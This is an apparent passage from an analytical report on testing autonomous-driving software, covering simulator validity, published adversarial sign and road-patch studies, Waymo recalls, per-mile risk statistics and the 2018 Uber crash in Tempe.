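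This is good evidence that the method can detect a large, deliberate change in what a steering network uses, but it's less clear that it can rank ordinary simulated images. When the researchers used a simpler gradient method to find what the networks relied on, the two methods agreed well for drivable areas (a correlation of 0.87) but barely at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The simulated images also weren't very good. Agreement between the steering outputs averaged 0.32, where 1 is perfect, so relatively few pairs had the right output for the wrong reason.

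Attempts to train the generators to preserve the evidence brought no significant improvement. Safaei and colleagues suggest reviewing or rejecting a simulated test when there is a mismatch, while a match removes only one of several doubts about the test. Their experiments used single images, so they don't show whether a mismatch changes how a car drives.

### Combining a fast simulator with a detailed one

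A more detailed simulator should narrow the gap between simulation and the road, but it takes longer to run, so testers can try fewer scenarios. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) use a fast simulator and a detailed one, and choose between them for each scenario. They first run a few hundred scenarios in both and train a classifier to predict whether the two verdicts will match, based on settings such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance. An evolutionary search then generates new scenarios. Each one runs in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise.

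The tests covered two driving systems that researchers also use on real cars. Autoware Mini had to brake for a crossing pedestrian and react to a car cutting in, and the planner FrenetiX had to change lanes on a motorway. The fast simulators, which left out realistic sensors and used simpler physics, were about two to four times as fast as the detailed ones.

The fast and detailed simulators produced the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but in nearly all of those scenarios the car passed in both. The fast simulators reproduced only 11% of the detailed simulator's failures for one system and 25% for the other. Sorokin and colleagues write that the fast simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but the precision and recall reported in the paper imply the opposite.

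The next table shows the average number of failures each method found in the same amount of time, counting only those that the detailed simulator confirmed. The surrogate method uses a statistical model to predict how dangerous a scenario will be, and runs the detailed simulator only when the prediction is uncertain.

| Test | Fast only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
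| Pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found the most failures in every test, but a failure didn't have to be a collision. In the pedestrian test, for example, it counted as a failure if the vehicle came within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving.

The classifier seems to explain only a small part of the advantage. SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini, and 22% more for FrenetiX, than a version that chose between the two simulators at random. By that ratio, the random version would have found about 36 failures for the lane change, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator found alone.

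Collecting the classifier's training data for the pedestrian test took 7.4 hours, and each search took three. The researchers divided the collection time across six searches. If a team ran only one search, SimFusion would need about 152 seconds per failure, compared with 142 for the detailed simulator alone. The method saves time when engineers test the same system repeatedly, provided that software changes don't make the classifier out of date.

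SimFusion is much better at finding failures than at showing that there are none. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% in the lane-change test. They also didn't repeat any of the simulated failures with a real car.

### Altered signs and road surfaces

The adversarial patterns in *Mind the Gap!* existed only in the image data, even when the car was real. Some security researchers have tested transfer with physical objects, such as altered signs, which also have to fool the network from many distances and angles, and in changing light.

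Early results suggested that altering a physical sign could fool a classifier. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their network misread the sign in about 85% of the frames they checked. But it was a research network that only classified signs and did not control the car, and the researchers first cropped each frame to the sign.

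*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), presented at the NDSS security conference, reports how attacks from earlier research performed against commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they didn't generally work on other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the earlier research had suggested.

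One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign after recognising it. Suppose a sign is visible in 60 frames and the network has an independent 85% chance of misreading it in each. The chance that it misreads all 60 is about one in 17,000, so a system that remembered a single correct reading would almost always get the sign right. Errors on successive frames aren't independent, so the true chance of misreading all 60 would be higher. Memory can also make things worse, because a system that briefly detects a sign where there is none may remember that too.

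A car may fail to detect a sign without breaking a traffic rule. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that none of the representative stop-sign attacks it examined made a complete driving system run the sign. The attacks' designers had tested them only on detectors, without properly accounting for how the sign grows in the image as the car approaches or how the car brakes. When the researchers accounted for both, violations became much more common. The original attacks' failure is therefore weak evidence that complete systems are safe from such attacks.

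Altered road surfaces may be a more serious problem, because a steady steering error soon takes a car out of its lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) used 80 scenarios based on recorded drives to test a driver-assistance system that people use on ordinary cars. An altered patch of road caused the system to steer out of its lane in more than 97% of the scenarios, after less than a second on average, which leaves a driver little time to react. When they tested a real car, the researchers fed the effects of the attack into the software instead of altering a road. Whether the high success rate would hold on a real road therefore depends on how closely their altered recordings match what a camera would record there.

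## Failures of driverless cars in public service

The driverless car failures that US regulators documented in 2025 and 2026 involved school buses, roadworks, police officers and floods. None involved tampering with a road or sign. In many cases, the cars detected what was in front of them but still did the wrong thing. Most of the public record concerns Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the country.

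The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigates suspected defects, and a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall. Waymo owns all its cars, so a recall usually means a software update. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, federal law requires a recall notice even if the company has already fixed the fault. The number of vehicles in a recall is therefore the number that ran the faulty software, though the fault may have shown up in only a few of them.

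### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to such a bus, crossed in front of it and drove down its left side. According to NHTSA, it passed close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 more cases, including one in which a student was still crossing the road.

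NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars detected the bus and stopped, or began to stop. But Waymo had programmed them not to block priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, so the car drove on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

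The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour until it was combined with a new prediction method, so a test of the prediction software alone could easily have missed the fault.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

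Austin alone had counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and the school district pointed out that the latest came after the fix. At least eight of the 20 were therefore not among those 12 citations, and either had another cause or hadn't yet been traced.

One later case had a different cause: the car handled the situation correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary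 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall remedy had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

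The update didn't remove every cause of the incidents, but most of them may have followed the fix partly because that period was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were five incidents a month before the fix and two a month over nine school months afterwards, there would be ten before and 18 after, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 60%. However, Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If the incidents also stopped then, those after the fix fell within about four months, and the longer period explains much less.

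### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. At the launch, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can differ there, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo's cars still failed around both construction and police activity, even though the company knew in advance that these situations were a concern.

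The first recall for driving into closed lanes covered 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. It says the cars did not recognise the signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane on 18 May. Waymo blames the software for giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" for failing to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning fault and the second a perception fault, but Waymo doesn't specify which caused each incident.

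A passenger in one of the May incidents saw construction signs and police lights ahead. The car sped up, he told CBS News.

Waymo addressed both possibilities by improving its cars' recognition of construction zones, raising the zones' priority over other hazards, and making the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also gave them better information about planned closures. Waymo started updating the cars on 16 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

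The problem came back in the autumn. The next recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury. Recall 26E086 covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

These 11 incidents in 40 days were about as frequent as the 13 that Waymo dated in its first filing, which fell within 38 days. But the comparison is too rough to show that the June update had no effect. Waymo mentioned "other events" in the first filing without counting them, its service area grew over the summer, and neither count comes with the number of freeway miles the cars drove or construction zones they encountered.

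The incidents also came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three on 9 November. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones until someone closes the route to them, whereas a confusing closure might mislead one human driver and not the next. Shared errors also limit DeepXplore, which can't detect a mistake that all its networks make.

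On 6 November, a Waymo came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. The Waymo tried to overtake and briefly used the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. It presumably detected the patrol cars, since it tried to get around them, but apparently didn't interpret their weaving as an order to stay behind.

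California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the traffic break and an incident on 5 November in which three cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV stressed that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

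Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy, so the only protection under the recall was keeping the cars off freeways.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed a second recall, 26E087, on the same day as the one for closed lanes. It followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to the fullest account, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) from the car-news site AutoSpies, the Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A shorter Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway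 lanes, manual traffic control*, also says the car obeyed the officer before losing sight of them.

The software may have interpreted every image correctly. The first images show an officer telling the car to stop. In the later ones, no officer is visible and the way looks clear, so driving on would be reasonable from those images alone. The right decision depends on remembering the earlier signal. A network like DAVE-2 couldn't make that decision, however accurate its vision was, because it sees only one frame at a time.

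An object tracker would help only partly. It could record that an officer was still standing behind a passing lorry, but the planner must also keep following the officer's last instruction. If it followed the instruction for too long, the car would keep waiting after the officer had left. Waymo started sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November.

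### Water, chains and a child between cars

Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 because its cars could perceive a hazard and still not respond strongly enough. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. As with the freeways, Waymo first restricted where the cars could go while it worked on the software.

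An older fault looks more like a perception error. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 because their software sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects such as chains and gates. The filing lists 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, none with injuries, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. While investigating the same software, NHTSA noted that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Waymo had finished installing the fix by the end of 2024.

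A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is harder to classify. A nine-year-old got out of a car queuing near an elementary school and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front. A Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

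The limit there was 25 mph, although a 15 mph zone ended about 12 metres back. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 4.8 metres to stop from 17 mph and 1.7 metres from 10 mph, not counting reaction time. The car may have detected the child as soon as she was visible and still have been going too fast for a street full of children and parked cars. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, so it's too early to call this a software fault.

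### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance system concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, which makes it the closest match to the lighting and weather changes that generated tests use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025), the inquiry was still under way and followed reports of four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. An inquiry isn't a finding of a defect, and four crashes are too few to show how often poor visibility causes problems.

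DeepXplore's uniform lighting change is only a loose match even for low sun and fog. Low sun can wash out one part of the image and leave the rest readable, and fog hides distant objects more than near ones. DeepTest's fog filter or a diffusion model comes closer, if the images are valid.

A test image also leaves out the driver. Tesla's system requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary, but glare that hides a pedestrian from the camera may also hide them from the driver, so both safeguards can fail together. A useful test would therefore check whether the system detects the pedestrian, and whether it detects poor visibility and slows down or warns the driver early enough.

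### Which tests could have found these failures

The failures fall into four types. In a single-image misperception, the software misses or misidentifies something visible in one image. In a loss of information over time, it gets the right information but doesn't keep it. In a misread rule or context, it detects the objects but doesn't recognize how a driver must respond to them. In a planning failure, it has the information it needs but chooses a bad action.

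The failure types in the table, and the judgements about which tests could have produced each failure, are inferences from the published descriptions. Neither Waymo nor the regulators sort the failures into these types.

| Failure | Most likely type | Gradient search on single frames | Altered-image test | Closed-loop scenario search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | Single-image misperception | Possibly | Yes, if it adds chains | Yes, with realistic sensors |
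| Tesla crashes in glare, fog or dust | Single-image misperception | Possibly | Yes | Yes, with realistic images |
| Hidden traffic officer | Loss of information over time | No | No | Yes |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Misread context | No | No | Yes |
| School bus, January 2026 | Misread context, by a person | No | No | Only with a simulated assistant |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Misread rule | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
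| Coned-off lanes, May 2026 | Planning or misread context | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes |
| Police traffic break | Misread context | No | No | Yes |
| Flooded lane | Planning | No | No | Yes |
| Child in Santa Monica | Planning, if a fault at all | No | No | Yes |

The table omits the closed-lane incidents of October and November because news accounts of the filing describe what the cars did but not why.

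A gradient search like DeepXplore's would have been little use for the autumn school-bus failures, because the cars had detected the bus and the fault came later, when the software predicted whose path the car was blocking. The search might have found an image in which one network missed a chain or a closure sign. But Waymo's cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so changing the camera image alone might not have made the whole system miss the object.

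A "yes" in the last column is also generous, because a closed-loop search can only combine things that someone has put into the simulator. SafePlanner, for example, varied the behaviour of one other vehicle, so it could not have produced an officer giving hand signals. Testers would first have needed to think of stop arms, hand signals and weaving patrol cars. The search could then have found difficult situations involving them, such as a lorry that hides the officer for two seconds just as the junction clears.

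The usual scores would also misdirect the search. Suppose a car illegally passes a school bus while the nearest child is ten metres away, and on another run it legally passes a parked van with 1.5 metres to spare. A search for the smallest distance would discard the first run and build on the second. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus and closed-lane filings, so a search only for crashes or near misses could have failed to find these faults. The score needs to include traffic rules, which somebody has to write down along with their exceptions.

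The table does not show that single-frame tests are useless, because recall filings include only failures that got through the company's own tests. The public record would contain few single-image errors if developers already catch most of them before release, or if tracking and other sensors stop them from affecting the car. The record does show that single-frame tests miss many serious failures.

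### Failures against miles driven

A fleet that drives millions of miles will produce some alarming videos even if it is safer than human drivers. Waymo's main evidence that its cars are safer is a comparison between their crashes per mile without a human at the wheel and an estimate for human drivers in the places where it operates. By November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). In May 2025 its figures were 81% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, 78% fewer with injuries and 62% fewer that were reported to the police.

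Outside analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled, but mainly because it had more cars on the road. The analysis compares Waymo only with its own past record, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

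The estimate of the human crash rate is the weakest part of the comparison. People often don't report minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. If Waymo's cars drive on easier roads or stay off the streets in bad weather, an unadjusted comparison will make Waymo look safer than it is. The estimate has to match the roads and conditions and correct for unreported crashes, and each correction involves judgement. Comparing only serious crashes reduces the reporting problem, since few go unreported, but they are rare, so a handful more or fewer can change the percentage.

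An average over all miles can also hide a bad software release. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles when an update doubles its crash rate, and the company takes two months to notice. At two million miles a week, roughly what NHTSA estimated for Waymo in October 2025, the fleet would drive about 17 million miles with the faulty software. The crash rate over all 117 million miles would rise by only about 15%. Judging whether today's software is safe requires figures for recent releases, which are less certain because they cover fewer miles.

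The average is also weaker evidence about freeways than about city streets. Waymo's public freeway service was a year old when California banned it, and Waymo had restricted the service for part of that year.

Most of the failures above don't enter the crash comparison because they involved no crash. The rate per mile isn't very informative for them either. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus fault over 50 days, or about one per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles had no school bus in sight. A better measure is the share of stopped buses that the cars pass illegally, compared with the same share for human drivers.

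Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, has claimed that the November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). According to the recall filing, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but the filing gives no rate for people or Waymo. The five human drivers who passed the bus in Austin in January suggest that the human rate isn't low, but they are poor evidence for a comparison because investigators examined that bus only after a Waymo had passed it too.

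## Estimating risk and testing safely on public roads

Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts crashes over the miles its cars drove. A search like DeepXplore's counts failures among inputs that the software picked because they were likely to cause them. Pei and colleagues got 1,930 difference-inducing inputs from 2,000 seeds for one steering network, but that 97% doesn't measure how often the network fails on the road. A longer search or a larger permitted change to each image would raise the count even if the network stayed the same. To estimate risk from these failures, a developer has to know how often cars meet the conditions that cause them and what the failures lead to.

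### From a failure to harm per mile

For each scenario $s$, let $e_s$ be the exposure, meaning how many times per mile the car meets it. Let $f_s$ be the chance that the car fails in one encounter, and $h_s$ the chance that such a failure harms someone. The risk is the sum over all scenarios:

$$\text{harm per mile} = \sum_s e_s \cdot f_s \cdot h_s$$

Suppose a car meets low sun on a wet road once in 10,000 miles. It fails to see the vehicle ahead in 30% of those encounters, and 1% of the failures injure someone. This gives

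$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.3 \times 0.01 = 3 \times 10^{-7}$$

or three injuries in 10 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, put the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, using US figures for 2013. This one condition would therefore cause about two fifths as many injuries as human drivers cause in all conditions together. If the condition were 100 times rarer, the same weakness would cause only three injuries in a billion miles.

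Here are made-up figures for three conditions, with the number of failures that a search might find in each:

| Condition | Failures found | Car meets it once in | Chance of failure | Chance of harm | Harm per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, wet road | 40 | 10,000 miles | 30% | 1% | 300 |
| Low sun, wet road, dirty lens | 900 | 1 million miles | 30% | 1% | 3 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van at night | 5 | 100,000 miles | 2% | 50% | 100 |

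A team that ranked its repairs by the number of failures would start with the dirty lens, which accounts for less than 1% of the harm, and leave until last the pedestrian case, which accounts for a quarter of the harm.

Exposure is the easiest of the three to measure for common conditions. Developers can take it from driving logs, weather records and traffic counts. For very rare conditions, the logs may contain one example or none.

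The chance of failure should come from closed-loop tests on a random sample of the ways the condition can occur, not just the worst ones. It also has to use the same unit as the exposure, so the share of frames that fail can't be put directly into the formula. If a car spends ten seconds in low sun and its camera takes 30 frames a second, one encounter has 300 frames. A network that fails on 1% of frames will fail at least once in 95% of encounters if the errors are independent, but in only 1% of encounters if every frame fails in some encounters and none fail in the others.

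The chance that a perception error causes harm is usually the least known part of a risk estimate. It depends on the car's speed, who else is nearby, and whether tracking, another sensor or a human driver catches the mistake. Crash databases help with part of this, such as how often a collision at a given speed injures a pedestrian, but they leave out errors that nobody noticed because nothing happened. Single-frame tests provide no information about the chance of harm.

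Like a closed-loop search, the formula also includes only the scenarios that somebody has thought of.

### How many miles driving alone would take

A simpler approach is to ignore individual scenarios and count deaths over a very large number of miles. If the chance of a death in any one mile is $F$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below $F$ has to drive far enough that this chance falls to 5%:

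$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.00 by $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ gives about 275 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's figure.

The requirement of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

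Less severe events are more common, so they take fewer miles to measure:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human one, with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

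All three rows use 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. If that requirement were lowered to 50%, five billion miles would be enough to test for an improvement in the death rate.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. They concluded that developers couldn't show their cars were safe enough before release through test driving alone.

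When they wrote, Google had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By NHTSA's rough estimate, Waymo was driving two million miles a week in late 2025. At that rate, 275 million miles takes a little over two and a half years. The 200 million miles Waymo reported in 2026 already exceed what the table requires to detect a 20% reduction in injuries. But Waymo drove most of those miles after it had started carrying the public, so they couldn't have informed the decision to start doing so.

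The software also changes in the meantime. Suppose a company drives two million miles a week and releases a new version every month, so each version covers about 8.7 million miles. If nobody dies, the company can be 95% confident only that the version's death rate is less than about 32 times the human rate. Adding up the miles from many versions makes sense if the changes are small, but a small change can introduce a new fault, as Waymo's prediction update did with school buses.

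Ordinary driving is better at showing that a condition is rare. If a fleet logs ten million miles without meeting the condition, the same formula gives 95% confidence that it occurs fewer than three times per ten million miles. If the condition causes a failure 30% of the time, and a failure causes an injury 1% of the time, the risk is at most about one injury per billion miles. This limit holds only for the places and seasons in the logs, so ten million miles in Phoenix can't usefully limit estimates of how often cars elsewhere will meet snow.

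### Testing rare conditions directly

Scenario tests require less driving because they start in the dangerous situation. A car that encounters low sun on a wet road once in 10,000 miles needs about ten million miles to encounter it 1,000 times. A simulator can run 1,000 encounters one after another. If the car fails in 300 of them, the developer knows its chance of failure in that situation to within about three percentage points. The developer can then estimate the risk by multiplying that chance by how often the situation occurs and by the chance that a failure causes harm.

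Within a scenario, most versions may still be easy. Importance sampling makes the hard ones more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If versions occur in traffic with probability $p(x)$ and the tester draws them with probability $q(x)$, the estimated chance of failure is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is the weight of the run. It is small for versions that the tester has made artificially common.

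For example, suppose that in real traffic 1% of the cars that cut in leave a dangerously short gap. The tester makes half of 1,000 simulated cut-ins short. A short cut-in then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and an ordinary one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the car fails in 100 of the short cut-ins and none of the others, the estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.02}{1{,}000} = 0.002$$

or two failures per 1,000 real cut-ins. The unweighted share of failures, 10%, would be 50 times too high. Without importance sampling, the tester would expect only two failures in 1,000 runs and would need about 50,000 runs to see 100.

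The reduction in test runs depends on knowing how common short gaps are. If they make up 3% of real cut-ins instead of 1%, the true failure rate is about three times the estimate. The tester also has to keep sampling ordinary cut-ins, even though they seem safe, because one failure among them would add 1.98/1,000 to the estimate and roughly double it. If 99% of the runs had short gaps, only about ten ordinary cut-ins would remain, and the tester would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of ordinary cut-ins.

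A simulator's errors also carry over into the estimate, no matter how many runs are made. Safaei and colleagues point out that statistical methods for scenario testing assume that simulation provides valid evidence. A narrow confidence interval around a simulated failure rate accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between the simulation and reality.

Testers can't simply apply this weighting to the failures that DeepXplore or an evolutionary search finds. The search doesn't draw its inputs from a known distribution, because each step depends on the results of the one before. Nobody knows how likely a camera is to record a particular altered image, either. Testers can still use the search to learn where failures cluster, build a sampling distribution that favours those regions, and estimate the failure rate from fresh cases drawn from it.

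Kalra and Paddock also list simulation, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies as ways to supplement road miles. They expect some uncertainty to remain when a service opens, whichever methods a developer combines, so they recommend starting with small pilots and adapting regulations as evidence comes in.

### The crash in Tempe

Lambertenghi and colleagues note that road tests expose other road users to the failures that testers hope to find. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

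The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected her; the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as a vehicle, not moving |
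| 3.9 | 45 mph | Predicted that the "vehicle" would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
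| 1.2 | 43 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Gave up control when the operator turned the wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class. After each change, it treated her as standing still or predicted her path from what a vehicle or bicycle usually does in that lane. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have worked out that something was crossing the road, even without knowing what it was.

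The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to consider people who cross away from crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely came across such pedestrians during tests, and Uber trained them to watch for these pedestrians on a closed course with motorised dummies. Uber still hadn't fixed the gap after its cars had driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times.

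Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, this "action suppression" stopped the car from braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The software didn't warn the operator when the second began. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits afterwards, it would slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

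Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the one-second suppression began. A rough calculation suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, because the brakes would have taken more than a second to reach the full force allowed. The earlier mistakes mattered more, since the car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the same limits.

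The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. The two companies said that the radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but the braking would almost certainly have helped.

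The operator was the remaining safeguard, and her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

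The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, a problem known as automation complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash, partly to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones. The NTSB listed the woman's crossing, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's lax oversight as further factors.

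The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing self-driving systems on public roads and evaluate whether each plan has adequate safeguards, including monitoring of the operators. It asked Arizona to require testers to submit an application with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and operator inattention, and to have experts review the application before issuing a permit. It asked the association of state motor-vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also recommended that Uber finish introducing a formal safety management system.

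Uber had already made several changes by then. Its software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer suppressed emergency braking, and Volvo's system stayed on. When tests resumed in December 2018, two people rode in each car, a camera alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away from the road for long, and the cars stayed below 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a car with newer software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This result is encouraging but limited, because engineers who know how a crash happened can easily fix that particular one.

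### Safer stages of testing

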